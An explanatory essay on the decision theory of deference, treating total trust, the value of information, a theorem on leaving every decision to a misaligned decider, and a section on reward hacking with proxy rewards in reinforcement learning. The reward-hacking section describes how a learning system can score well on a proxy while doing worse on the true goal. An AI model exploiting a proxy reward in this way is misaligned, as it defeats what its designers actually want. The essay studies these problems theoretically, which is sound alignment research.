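# Deferring to deciders with misaligned or non-expected-utility preferences

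## When should you let someone decide for you if you both want the same things?

In decision theory, deference means letting another party's choice replace one's own. Patients leave the choice of a drug to a physician, savers leave a portfolio to a fund manager, and some organisations leave decisions to AI systems. The party who takes over usually knows more or can do more, but also tends to want something slightly different. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that people hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and rely on doctors who give each case less thought than the patient would wish. Decision theorists who study deference ask when it is rational to hand over a decision despite such differences.

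The theory starts with an easier case, in which the two parties want the same things and differ only in their beliefs. Even here, the obvious rule of deferring to whoever knows more has to be revised considerably before it can be proved.

### States, acts and the test for deference

In decision theory, an act is something the chooser can do, a state is a way the world might be that she does not control, and an outcome is what results from an act in a given state. Utility is a number that measures how much she prefers an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when she thinks rain is 60% likely. If she takes it, she ends up dry but encumbered, with a utility of 5 whatever the weather. If she leaves it, her utility is 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't.

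An act's expected utility is the average of its utilities in the possible states, weighted by the probability of each state. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Under expected utility theory, the walker should choose the act with the higher expected utility, so she takes the umbrella. Her situation is a decision problem, which is a set of available acts, each with a payoff that depends on which state is actual.

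The best act depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as the order of the outcomes. Suppose the utilities were 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. The ranking is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now wins by 4.4 to 4. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, changes no choice. If one triples the walker's original utilities and adds 7, taking the umbrella still wins, by 22 to 19. Two parties therefore share preferences in the relevant sense even if one's utilities are three times the other's.

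A principal defers to a decider when it commits to letting the decider's choice stand before seeing what that choice is. The principal is the person or body whose values count and who must choose whether to hand over the decision. The decider is the person, institution or AI system that would make it.

Suppose the walker can leave the umbrella decision to a housemate who has looked at a barometer. She does not know what the barometer reads, but she thinks the housemate will judge the weather correctly with probability *r*, whether it rains or stays dry, and will act on that judgement. If it rains, the housemate's choice gives her 5 with probability *r* and nothing otherwise. If it stays dry, it gives her 10 with probability *r* and 5 otherwise. Averaged over the weather, deferring is worth 2 + 5*r*. If the housemate is right four times in five, deferring is worth 6 to her, one more than her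 own best act. At *r* = 0.6 the two options tie, and below that she should decide for herself.

In the general case, too, the principal should defer when the expected utility of the decider's choice is at least that of her own best act. She calculates both using her own probabilities and utilities. The decider's confidence in itself matters only if it affects the decider's choices, and the principal treats her uncertainty about the decider as she treats her uncertainty about the weather.

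*Deference and Delegation*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, builds on this idea for a decider who has the same basic preferences as the principal and more accurate beliefs. It also raises the question of what happens if the decider's preferences differ from the principal's, are not preferences in any natural sense, or do not fit any reasonable picture of an expected-utility maximiser. The test still makes sense in all of these cases, since it depends only on what the decider would choose and what that choice would be worth to the principal.

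### Why the principal need not copy the decider's probabilities

A natural starting point is that deferring to someone who shares your preferences means believing what they believe. *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) gives a simple example, in which a person who defers completely to the local weather forecaster assigns rain a probability of 60%, given that the forecaster does. Under the general principle, which philosophers call Reflection, the principal adopts a set of probabilities on the supposition that the decider has them.

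Reflection is enough to justify deference. Whatever the decider turns out to believe, the principal would agree with its estimates on learning them, and so would endorse the act it picks. But Reflection rules out too many deciders, including experts that Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call "modest", meaning less than certain that their own opinions are the ones that deserve deference. Suppose a patient resolves to follow the best-informed doctor on the ward, whoever that is. That doctor may be only 80% sure that she is the best informed, and may give the other 20% to a colleague with different opinions. If the patient supposes that this doctor's opinions are the expert ones, then on that supposition his probability that they are is 1. Reflection requires him to copy the doctor's 0.8 instead, which he cannot do however good the doctor is.

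This doesn't make deference a bad idea, as a small example from Herrmann and colleagues shows. There are two states, *a* and *b*, and the principal gives each a probability of 0.5. If the state is *a*, the decider gives *a* a probability of 0.8 and *b* a probability of 0.2. If the state is *b*, the decider gives *a* a probability of 0.1 and *b* a probability of 0.9. The decider is modest because, in either state, it gives some probability to the state in which the decider has the other set of probabilities. Reflection also fails, because if the principal learned that the decider's probability for *a* was 0.8, she could infer that the state was *a*, and her own probability for *a* would go to 1 rather than 0.8.

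The pair now has a choice between two bets. A bet on *a* wins 1 in state *a* and loses 1 in state *b*, and a bet on *b* does the reverse. The principal expects 0 from either bet, so deciding alone is worth 0. In state *a*, the decider expects 0.6 from betting on *a* and −0.6 from betting on *b*, so it bets on *a*. In state *b*, it expects −0.8 from betting on *a* and 0.8 from betting on *b*, so it bets on *b*. The decider wins in both states, so deferring is worth 1.

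Deferring is still better when the stakes change. If a bet wins 1 in state *a* and loses 3 in state *b*, the principal would decline it, since she expects to lose 1. The decider accepts in state *a*, where it expects to gain 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and declines in state *b*. Leaving the bet to the decider is therefore worth 0.5 to the principal, compared with 0 if she decides alone.

Some philosophers have tried to fix Reflection with a small amendment, called New Reflection. The principal supposes that the decider has certain probabilities and then adopts the ones the decider would have if it, too, learned that fact. The doctor's self-doubt then causes no contradiction. But Dorst and colleagues show that the amended principle still allows deciders nobody should follow. With the same two states and the principal's even probabilities, a decider might give the actual state a probability of only 0.2,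 whichever state it is. If this decider learned what its own probabilities were, it would correctly identify the state, and so would the principal, so New Reflection holds. The decider has not learned this when it acts, however, so it chooses the wrong bet every time, and deferring to it is worth −1.

### Total trust

Reflection is too strict and New Reflection too lax because both concern what to believe on learning the decider's full set of probabilities, and the principal never learns these. Only the choices they lead to affect her. Dorst and colleagues therefore define deference in terms of choices. They say that a principal "values" a decider if, in every decision problem, she expects the decider's choice to have at least as much utility as any act she could pick herself. This is universal deference, the willingness to leave every decision problem to the decider. They then look for a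 condition on beliefs that holds exactly when the principal values the decider.

The condition they found is total trust. On learning that the decider's estimate of any quantity is at least *t*, the principal's own estimate is at least *t*. In symbols, for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*,

E[*X* | the decider's estimate of *X* ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*,

where E is the principal's expectation. A quantity here can be anything with a numerical value in each state, including the payoff of an act. When *X* takes the value 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false, the estimate of *X* is simply the probability of the statement. Total trust asks the principal to end up on the same side of every threshold as the decider, and leaves her free to disagree about the exact figure. The condition also works downwards: on learning that an estimate is at most *t*, hers is at most *t*.

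In the two-state example, one can confirm total trust by cases. Let *X* be worth *x* in state *a* and *y* in state *b*. Suppose the decider's estimate reaches the threshold only in state *a*. Learning this reveals the state, so the principal's estimate becomes *x*. The decider's estimate in state *a* is 0.8*x* + 0.2*y*, which is higher than the estimate in state *b*, where *y* gets more weight. So *x* must be larger than *y*, and must itself reach the threshold. The same argument works for state *b* with the letters exchanged. If the decider's estimate reaches the threshold in both states, the principal learns nothing, and her estimate stays halfway between *x* and *y*. This midpoint is a weighted average of the decider's two estimates, with weights 4/7 and 3/7, so it also reaches the threshold.

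The central theorem of *Deference Done Better* is that total trust holds exactly when deferring is never worse than deciding for oneself in any decision problem. Half of the proof shows that if total trust fails, deferring is worse in some problem. When total trust fails, there are some *X* and *t* for which the principal's estimate of *X*, given that the decider's estimate is at least *t*, is below *t*. Now suppose the choice is between *X* and a fixed sum just below *t*. The decider takes *X* in exactly those states where its estimate is at least *t*. Across those states, the principal expects *X* to bring less than the fixed sum, so she expects to do better by taking the fixed sum herself than by deferring.

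The other half is simpler to prove when there are only two acts. The decider picks the first act when its estimate of the difference between the two payoffs is at least zero. By total trust, the principal's estimate of that difference, on learning this, is also at least zero, so she expects the pick to do at least as well as the alternative. The same reasoning covers the second act. With three or more acts, whether the decider picks a given act no longer depends on a single threshold, so the proof instead considers the payoff of a fixed act minus the payoff of whatever the decider would pick. Dorst and colleagues show that if deference loses in a problem, then for some act and some positive threshold, the decider's estimate of this difference passes the threshold only in states where it picks that act. The difference is zero in those states, so on learning that the estimate passed the threshold,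 the principal would estimate the difference at zero, and total trust fails.

The condition needs to cover quantities as well as the probabilities of statements. Dorst earlier proposed requiring agreement across thresholds only for probabilities, including conditional ones, and conjectured that this would suffice. A computer search helped find a counterexample with three states. The principal gives them probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and she meets the weaker condition with respect to a certain decider. Suppose a bet pays 29 in the first state and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. In every state, the decider expects a gain of at least 0.3 and accepts. The principal expects a loss of 0.26, so she should decide on this bet herself, even though she trusts the decider on the probability of every statement.

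Checking every possible quantity isn't feasible in larger problems, but Dorst and colleagues give a test that uses only the probabilities. The principal's probabilities must be a weighted average of the sets of probabilities she thinks the decider might have. Each of those sets must also be a weighted average of what its holder would believe on learning that it was the expert and what the other possible experts believe. The two-state decider passes because its 0.8 for state *a* lies between the 1 it would have on learning that it was the expert and the 0.1 of the alternative. The decider that always backs the wrong state fails because it gives the true state 0.2, which is not between the corresponding figures of 1 and 0.8. These results cover problems with a finite number of states.

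### Free information and accuracy

The idea that better-informed choices are worth more, judged by your current beliefs and preferences, is much older than the theory of deference. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces it through a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer posed in 1957. If a probability based on little evidence can be correct relative to that evidence, why should anyone prefer to act on a probability based on more? In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good answered by proving that someone who maximises expected utility never does worse in expectation by making a free observation before choosing, and does strictly better if the observation might change the choice in a way that matters. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s but did not publish it, Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved the theorem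 independently in 1954.

The umbrella example shows why this works. Suppose the walker reads the barometer herself, and it is right 80% of the time in both rainy and dry weather. With probability 0.56 it points to rain, and she takes the umbrella, for a utility of 5. With probability 0.44 it points to dry, and she leaves the umbrella behind, for an expected utility of about 7.3. Her overall expected utility is 6, compared with 5 if she doesn't look. She picks the best act given each reading, which cannot be worse in expectation than choosing the same act for every reading. The proof needs little more than this. If *f*(*j*, *k*) is the contribution of act *j* to expected utility when the observation gives result *k*, then summing the largest contribution for each result gives at least as much as summing the contributions of any single act over all results.

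The walker's figure is also 6 if she defers to the housemate who is right four times in five. In the calculation, a decider who shares her preferences and has seen more is equivalent to her own later self. The result about total trust therefore descends from Good's theorem and shares its assumptions, which Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. The observation must not disturb the thing observed, as it does when Costello, in an Abbott and Costello film, lights a match to make sure that it is dry. The chooser must also be certain that she will respond to the evidence properly and then take the act with the highest expected utility. This second assumption matters because deciders who follow other rules may refuse free information.

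Skyrms extended the theorem to cases where the chooser cannot say what she might learn, or expects no outside input and is simply about to think. The theorem still holds if she regards the coming change of mind as learning, in the sense that she would now adopt whatever probabilities she supposes she will end up with. This condition is Reflection applied to one's future self, and it has the same weakness as before. A person may reasonably expect to learn from an afternoon's thought and also expect to be unsure afterward whether she has weighed the evidence well. Dorst and colleagues replace Reflection with total trust as the test of a genuine learning experience, which extends the guarantee to future selves who have such doubts.

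Total trust is also equivalent to a condition on accuracy that does not involve acts or payoffs. The principal totally trusts the decider exactly when she expects the decider's estimates to be more accurate than her own on every reasonable measure, unless she is certain that the two coincide. A measure is reasonable here if it is "strictly proper", meaning that anyone who holds an estimate expects it to score better than any other fixed number. The Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between a probability and the truth, is a familiar example.

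The word "every" is essential to that theorem. Dorst and colleagues describe a case with three states, to which the principal gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. In the first two states the decider is 90% sure that the first is actual, and in the third it has the same probabilities as the principal. The principal expects a Brier penalty of 0.24 for her own probability that the first state is actual, and only 0.165 for the decider's. Suppose someone offers a ticket that costs 0.85 and pays 1 if the first state is actual. The decider buys whenever it is 90% sure, which the principal expects to happen half the time. She expects the first state to be actual in only 80% of those cases, so each purchase loses 0.05 on average. She would not buy the ticket herself, so deferring costs her 0.025 on average.

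A forecaster's better average score is therefore weaker grounds for deference than it looks. Levinstein explains in earlier work that a scoring rule can be read as the expected loss from acting on a given probability when you don't know which decision you will face. Different rules give weight to different decisions, so a forecaster that scores better on one rule does better over one mixture of decisions but may still do worse on a particular bet, such as a ticket priced at 0.85.

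### Trust on a single subject

Herrmann and colleagues think total trust on everything is rare in practice, even between parties with the same preferences. They prove that when preferences differ, universal deference also requires near-perfect alignment. Most real deference is limited to particular questions. People defer to a weather forecaster about rain, for example, but decide for themselves whether to throw out old bananas.

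Total trust adapts easily to a single subject. The principal trusts a decider on a subject if the condition holds, upwards and downwards, for every quantity whose value depends only on that subject. *Local Trust*, the second post in the *Deference and Delegation* series, gives the example of a forecaster, Alice, whose forecast is always one of four probabilities of rain. The principal's own probability of rain is 40%, and the table below shows her view of Alice's record. The last column gives the principal's expected payoff from letting Alice decide whether to take a bet that wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it does not.

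| Alice's forecast | How often she gives it | How often it then rains | Payoff if Alice decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | always | $28 |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% | −$2 |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% | $0 (she declines) |
| 0% | 1/5 | never | $0 (she declines) |

When Alice forecasts a 75% chance of rain, she is a little overconfident, and the principal would put the chance at 70%. But the principal still trusts Alice on rain. If the principal learned only that Alice's forecast was at least 75%, she would put the chance at exactly 75%, because the days when Alice is certain of rain offset the days when she is overconfident. If the principal learned only that the forecast was at most 25%, she would put the chance at about 17%.

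The bet in the table is close to the worst case for Alice. It pays on average only if the chance of rain is above 72%, and Alice accepts it at 75%, when the principal would rather she declined. Deferring is still better than not deferring. Alice's choice loses an expected $2 on one day in three and gains $28 on one day in fifteen, for an average gain of $1.20. The principal alone, at 40%, would decline and get nothing. The same holds for other stakes. Wherever the break-even chance lies, the days on which Alice accepts are, taken together, rainy enough to justify accepting, and the days on which she declines are dry enough to justify declining. If the principal could hear the forecast before choosing, she would turn the bet down at 75% and gain more, about $1.87 on average.

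Trusting Alice can differ from matching her probabilities even if she is entirely sure of them, because the trust is limited to one subject. Suppose the bet is changed so that it stands only if Alice's forecast is 75%. She accepts, and the principal expects to lose $2 whenever the bet stands. The payoff now depends on Alice's forecast as well as on the rain, and the principal knows better than Alice what her forecasts mean. Someone willing to leave even such bets to a decider who is certain of its own probabilities must match those probabilities exactly, so total trust and Reflection coincide in that special case.

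A decider can also be far too cautious and still merit deference on a subject. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, the principal's probability of rain is 50%, and the decider's is either 60% or 40%. The principal is convinced that it always rains when the decider's probability is 60% and never when it is 40%. The decider will never pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, even when knowing its forecast would make the principal certain of rain. But she does not know the forecast when she hands over the decision, so her probability is still 50% and she would not pay 90 cents either. At 55 cents, the decider buys on exactly the rainy days. The principal would not do better alone at any price.

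When *Deference Done Better* appeared, it was partly an open question how far these examples generalise. The equivalence between trust and expected accuracy holds for each quantity separately, so it applies to a single subject. Dorst and colleagues also showed that a principal who would leave every decision about a subject to a decider must trust it on that subject. They only conjectured the converse, that trusting a decider on a subject always makes it safe to defer to it on every decision about that subject.

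## What would justify leaving every decision to a decider with different preferences?

In the examples so far, the decider had the same preferences as the principal. Now suppose the housemate with the barometer is more cautious than the walker. They agree that staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10 and getting wet is worth 0, but he values staying dry with an umbrella at 8, while she values it at 5. The barometer is still right 80% of the time, and he draws the same conclusions from it as she would. When it points to rain, both want her to take the umbrella. When it points to dry, the chance of rain is still 27%, so leaving the umbrella is worth about 7.3 to both of them. Since 7.3 is more than her 5 but less than his 8, she would leave the umbrella and he would have her take it.

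If she lets him choose, she will carry the umbrella whatever the barometer reads and get a utility of 5. She would get the same by deciding alone, so deferring doesn't make her worse off here. But if she deferred to him on every decision, his caution would make her worse off in some of them.

### What the theorem requires

Herrmann and colleagues prove a result, their Theorem 3.4, about how far the two parties can differ under universal deference. Call any combination of beliefs and utilities that the decider might have a "mind". The principal supposes that she has learned which mind the decider has. If she would then strictly prefer one act to another, the decider must strictly prefer it too. This has to hold for every pair of acts and every mind she thinks possible. In symbols, for acts *f* and *g* and a mind *m*,

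if E[*u*(*f*) | *m*] > E[*u*(*g*) | *m*], then E*ₘ*[*v*(*f*)] > E*ₘ*[*v*(*g*)],

where E and *u* are the principal's expectation and utility, and E*ₘ* and *v* are those of a decider with mind *m*. Under four assumptions, the principal can rationally leave every decision to the decider if and only if this condition holds.

The theorem assumes that the decider is certain of its own beliefs and utilities, although the principal usually isn't certain of them. The housemate, for example, knows what the barometer reads and how much he minds her getting wet. The theorem also assumes that for any two acts and any event, there is a third act that has the results of the first if the event happens and of the second if it doesn't. "Take the umbrella if the barometer points to rain, and otherwise leave it" combines two acts in this way. Another assumption is that a decider who is indifferent between two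 acts might pick either.

Finally, the principal must prefer one outcome to another and be able to guarantee either one by choosing a suitable act. This requirement is modest by the standards of decision theory. Savage's classic derivation of expected utility assumed such a "constant" act for every outcome, although Gaifman and Liu showed in 2018 that two are essentially enough, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*.

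### Why one disagreement is enough

Suppose the condition fails for some mind, so that on learning the decider has it, the principal would prefer *f* to *g*, but the decider prefers *g* to *f*. We can then construct two new acts. If the decider has this mind, the first gives the results of *f* and the second gives the results of *g*. If the decider has any other mind, both give the results of the same third act, which can be any act.

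When the decider is offered this pair and has the mind in question, it knows that it does, so it ignores the states where the two acts coincide. It compares the acts as it would compare *f* and *g*, and picks the one the principal would reject. If it has any other mind, its choice makes no difference. The expected loss from deferring on this pair is therefore the probability of that mind multiplied by the amount by which the informed principal prefers *f* to *g*.

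For the walker, the pair could be "leave the umbrella if the barometer points to dry, and otherwise take it" and "take it whatever the barometer reads". The first is worth 6 to her and the second 5. The housemate picks the second, so she loses 1 by deferring. The barometer points to dry with probability 0.44, and she would then gain about 2.27 by leaving the umbrella, which gives the same loss (0.44 × 2.27 ≈ 1).

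The paper's appendix proves this half of the theorem, and the converse has a shorter proof. Suppose the condition holds, and take any decision problem. Whatever mind the decider has, it picks an act that it ranks at least as high as every alternative. If the informed principal strictly preferred an alternative, the decider would too, and would not have made this pick. So for each possible mind, the decider's choice is worth at least as much to her as any fixed act. This still holds when she averages over the minds, weighted by their probabilities, so deferring is at least as good as any act she could pick herself.

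Both halves depend on how the decider breaks ties. Suppose the decider and the principal both think a coin is fair and are indifferent between betting on heads at even odds and not betting. If the decider bet only when the coin was going to land tails, the principal would lose by deferring to it, even though they agree about everything. The way the decider breaks ties must therefore give no information about the state. Dorst and colleagues ensure this by letting the decider's choice depend only on its opinions. A random choice that is independent of the state would also work.

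### How near is "near-perfect"?

Herrmann and colleagues describe the condition as "near-perfect" alignment, but it doesn't require the two parties to agree beforehand. At a 60% chance of rain, the walker would take the umbrella, while a housemate with the same utilities who had just seen the barometer point to dry would leave it. The condition still holds because she would agree with him if she learned what he knows.

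Learning the decider's beliefs and preferences can change the principal's beliefs, but not her utilities for outcomes. So leaving every decision to the decider is justified only if it ranks any two outcomes as she does, except that it may prefer one where she is indifferent. How closely its utility differences between outcomes must match hers depends on which acts are available.

Suppose the walker's only possible outcomes are the original three, and acts can assign them to rain and dry weather in any way. Nine assignments are then possible after each barometer reading. The cautious housemate ranks all nine as the walker does, after either reading, as long as he values staying dry with the umbrella at between 3.75 and 6.25. If he valued it at 6 and she valued it at 5, she could still leave him every decision of this kind.

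The range shrinks as the acts become more finely graded. Suppose they can also depend on a draw from 100 tickets. The walker prefers carrying the umbrella to an act that leaves her dry and free on 49 tickets and wet on the rest, since that act is worth 4.9. If 51 tickets leave her dry and free, the act is worth 5.1, and she prefers it to the umbrella. To agree with her both times, the housemate must assign carrying the umbrella a utility between 4.9 and 5.1. As the acts become finer still, his utilities must match hers in everything except scale and zero point, and his probabilities must match those she would have if she learned what he thinks.

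Even large differences in belief can be harmless when acts are coarse. Suppose every act gives either a prize or nothing in each of two states. The informed principal thinks the states are equally likely, and the decider gives one of them a probability of 0.9. Both rank getting the prize in both states first and getting it in neither last. If the prize comes in only one state, the decider cares which state it is but the principal doesn't, so she can leave every decision to the decider.

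A decider who always knows the actual state only needs to rank outcomes in the right order. If the barometer were infallible, the cautious housemate would take the umbrella exactly when it was going to rain, whether he valued carrying it at 5 or 8. How much the decider prefers one outcome to another matters when he has to weigh possibilities against each other. "Near-perfect" fairly describes the requirement when the decider is uncertain and the acts are finely graded, but overstates it in simpler settings.

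### Decisions nobody will face

In an ordinary decision, a bad choice that a decider would make with one mind may be offset by good choices it would make with another. The spliced pair in the proof removes everything except the disagreement, so any disagreement defeats universal deference, even if the mind that disagrees is improbable and the loss is tiny. Herrmann and colleagues accept that a principal who hands over a narrower class of decisions can tolerate more misalignment.

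Splicing has similar effects when preferences are shared, as with the bet that stood only if Alice, the forecaster in *Local Trust*, put the chance of rain at 75%. Like that bet, the spliced acts in Theorem 3.4 have payoffs that depend on what the decider thinks, and many of them are artificial. A patient might let a surgeon choose between surgery and a drug, but no hospital offers a treatment that is surgery if the surgeon is fond of operating and a placebo otherwise. If such choices never come up, the theorem doesn't show that leaving the surgeon every real decision would be a mistake.

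Unusual decision problems still give some reason to worry, because other people often choose what to offer. An umbrella rental shop that has its own barometer and knows the housemate is cautious can make its offers on days when the barometer points to dry. So a principal who assumes that awkward problems are rare is also assuming that nobody gains by creating them.

### Deciders that doubt their own minds

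The assumption that the decider is certain of its own mind matters more than it might seem to. The decider from the two-state example gives state *a* a probability of 0.8 if *a* is actual and 0.1 if *b* is actual. It shares the principal's utilities, and she can leave it every decision. But she doesn't always agree with it when she learns its mind. Suppose a bet wins 1 in state *a* and loses 5 in state *b*. If the decider's probability for *a* is 0.8, the principal infers that the state is *a* and wants to accept. The decider expects a payoff of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and declines.

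Splicing can't turn this disagreement into a loss. The spliced bet pays 1 in state *a* and nothing in state *b*. The decider now accepts it, because the possible loss in *b* was its only reason to decline. A decider that was certain of its own mind would have ignored that loss from the start.

A principal can sometimes leave every decision to a self-doubting decider whose utilities differ noticeably from hers. For example, she can do so if the same decider counts every loss at twice its size while she counts gains and losses equally. The decider gives each state more weight when that state is actual, so the act it picks in a state does at least as well there as the act it would pick in the other state. Given its probabilities, if deferring does worse than some fixed act in state *a*, it does better in state *b*, and the gain is at least four times the loss on the decider's scale. If deferring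 does worse in *b*, the gain in *a* is at least nine times the loss. Doubling the losses can distort these comparisons by at most a factor of two, and the principal thinks the states equally likely, so she still gains on average by deferring.

Herrmann and colleagues argue that results about transparent, rational deciders set a lower bound on the difficulty of AI alignment, because opaque systems can only be harder to trust. But their idealised deciders are also certain about their own minds, which makes the condition for universal deference stricter. Their theorem is therefore a good argument against leaving every decision to a decider that has different values and is certain about its own mind, but it doesn't establish a minimum degree of alignment for deciders in general.

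### A parallel result about rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program tries to increase a numerical reward by learning a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each situation. Designers often can't write down exactly what they want, so they use a proxy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when this is safe. They call two reward functions "hackable" if some change of policy raises the expected total of one and lowers that of the other.

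Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is really worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (worth 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (worth 2). A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot definitely cleans or definitely skips each room. In that case, the kitchen is never worth enough to reverse the proxy's ranking of two options.

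This safety disappears if the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is really worth 1. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.9 scores only 0.9 but is really worth 1.9, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including randomised ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same value. Restricting the robot to policies that are nearly optimal, or that nearly always take the same action in a given situation, doesn't help.

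The proof is simple if the robot can pick a whole policy at random at the start and then stick to it. Suppose the true reward and the proxy are unhackable, and neither gives every policy the same total. Then some policy is best on both, since otherwise moving from the best policy on one reward to the best on the other would raise one total and lower the other. Some policy is worst on both for the same reason. Mixtures of these two policies produce every total in between. Any other policy therefore matches some mixture on the true reward and some mixture on the proxy. If these mixtures were different, one halfway between them would score higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other. They must therefore be the same mixture, so the two rewards rank all policies alike.

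Policies that randomise afresh at each step need a different argument. A policy's expected total is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. A policy set that allows small changes in every direction will include a policy with that change.

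Safe proxies are easier to come by when the decider chooses from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues state that a safe proxy with a different ranking always exists if at least two policies on the list behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly, because with only two policies, any proxy that isn't indifferent between them must either agree with the true reward or reverse it. The guarantee holds when the policies' action frequencies don't all lie on a single line.

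The results about deference and those about rewards both require a range of choices wide enough to expose any difference in preferences. Herrmann and colleagues get this range by splicing acts, and Skalse and colleagues by letting policies vary continuously. But Skalse and colleagues evaluate both rewards using the same, correct account of each policy's outcomes. In their setting, the decider has no extra knowledge that might compensate for its different aims, and the principal is certain about the decider's mind.

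Hackability also differs from the test for deference. The robot that ignores the kitchen has an unhackable proxy when it can't randomise, but it may leave the kitchen dirty because it is indifferent to cleaning it. Its owner then gets 2 instead of the 3 she would have chosen. Theorem 3.4 rules out this robot because the decider must have a strict preference wherever the informed principal has one. Conversely, a proxy that gives 3 for the attic and 1 for each other room is hackable, since it ranks the attic alone above the other two rooms together. Yet a robot with this proxy will clean everything if it is free to, as the owner wants.

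Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts behaviour that scores badly on the proxy but is actually excellent, even though a program training on the proxy is unlikely to find it. Their example is that a robot learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change along the way. They still conclude that a reward for a narrow task can't safely stand in for everything its designers value. They recommend limiting the available policies or the optimisation, and checking a learned policy before using it.

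Differences in belief cause similar reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* holds the reward fixed and compares a correct model of actions' consequences with a mistaken one. Over the same wide policy sets, the two models must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they produce the same ranking of all policies or one of them rates every policy equally good. The decider here has worse information, so this is not an objection to deferring to someone who knows more.

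A guarantee is possible if one ignores small reversals. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the mistaken model's probabilities for what happens next. The two models never disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε each, provided that the effective planning horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter, is at most

½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

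With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 11 steps. Reducing the error δ to 0.0001 raises the limit to 101 steps, so making the model a hundred times more accurate allows plans only about nine times as long. Within the limit, the mistaken model's estimate of any policy's total is off by at most ε, so using it instead of the correct model to choose a policy lowers the total by at most 2ε.

Comparing fewer policies also relaxes the requirement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the original definition "particularly strict" and, in one of its results, applies it only to a reference policy and the policy that maximises the learned reward. If the reference policy is what the principal would do on her own, this is close to the test for deferring on a single decision. The decider may rank other policies wrongly, as long as the one it would choose is at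 least as good for her as her own.

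## How much misalignment can better information outweigh in a limited class of decisions?

Theorem 3.4 concerns a principal who leaves every decision to the decider. Most principals delegate a narrower class of decisions, such as choosing a pension fund or selling a house. Within such a class, a difference in preferences may rarely change what the decider picks, and the benefit of the decider's knowledge may outweigh the harm from its occasional bad choices.

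### Differences that change no choice

Suppose a ticket costs *x*, which can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and pays 1 if it rains, so a buyer wins 1 − *x* or loses *x*. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely. The decider will see a forecast that moves its probability of rain to either 0.95 or 0.05. The principal thinks these outcomes are equally likely, and would adopt the decider's new probability if she learned it. Whatever the price, the decider expects to gain at least 0.15 by buying if its probability is 0.95, and to lose at least 0.15 if it is 0.05.

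Now suppose the decider also likes or dislikes betting itself, by a fixed amount on top of the winnings. If that amount is less than 0.15, the decider still buys exactly the tickets the principal would buy if she had seen the forecast, so the misalignment doesn't harm her.

A stronger distaste for betting does change some choices. If it is worth 0.3, the decider refuses a ticket priced at 0.7 even when it is 95% sure of rain, though the principal would want it to buy. But she would also have refused at that price if she had decided alone, so deferring leaves her no better or worse off. Deferring can't make her worse off at any price unless the distaste exceeds 0.45. With a distaste of 0.5, for example, the decider refuses every ticket that costs more than 0.45, including one at 0.46 that she would have bought for an expected gain of 0.04.

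Often the principal won't know the price when she hands over the decision. If every price from 0.2 to 0.8 is equally likely, she gains 0.075 on average by deciding alone. The table shows what she gains by deferring. That gain depends on the strength of the decider's taste for or against betting, but not on its direction.

| Strength of the taste | Average payoff from deferring | Loss due to the taste | Advantage over deciding alone |
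|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.15 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.150 |
| 0.30 | 0.197 | 0.028 | 0.122 |
| 0.45 | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 0.60 | 0.084 | 0.141 | 0.009 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.225 | −0.075 |

The break-even point is a taste of about 0.62, four times the level at which misalignment starts to matter. The loss grows slowly at first because the first choices to change have little at stake.

The strength of taste needed to change a choice depends on what the decider expects to gain, which may differ from what the principal would expect if she knew its forecast. For example, the underconfident forecaster from Herrmann and colleagues gives rain a probability of 60% when it is certain to rain and 40% when it is certain not to. If a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains costs 55 cents, buying it on a rainy day gains the principal 45 cents, but the forecaster expects to gain only 5. If the forecaster disliked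 betting by as little as 6 cents, it would never buy at that price, and the principal would lose 22.5 cents on average compared with a forecaster without that dislike.

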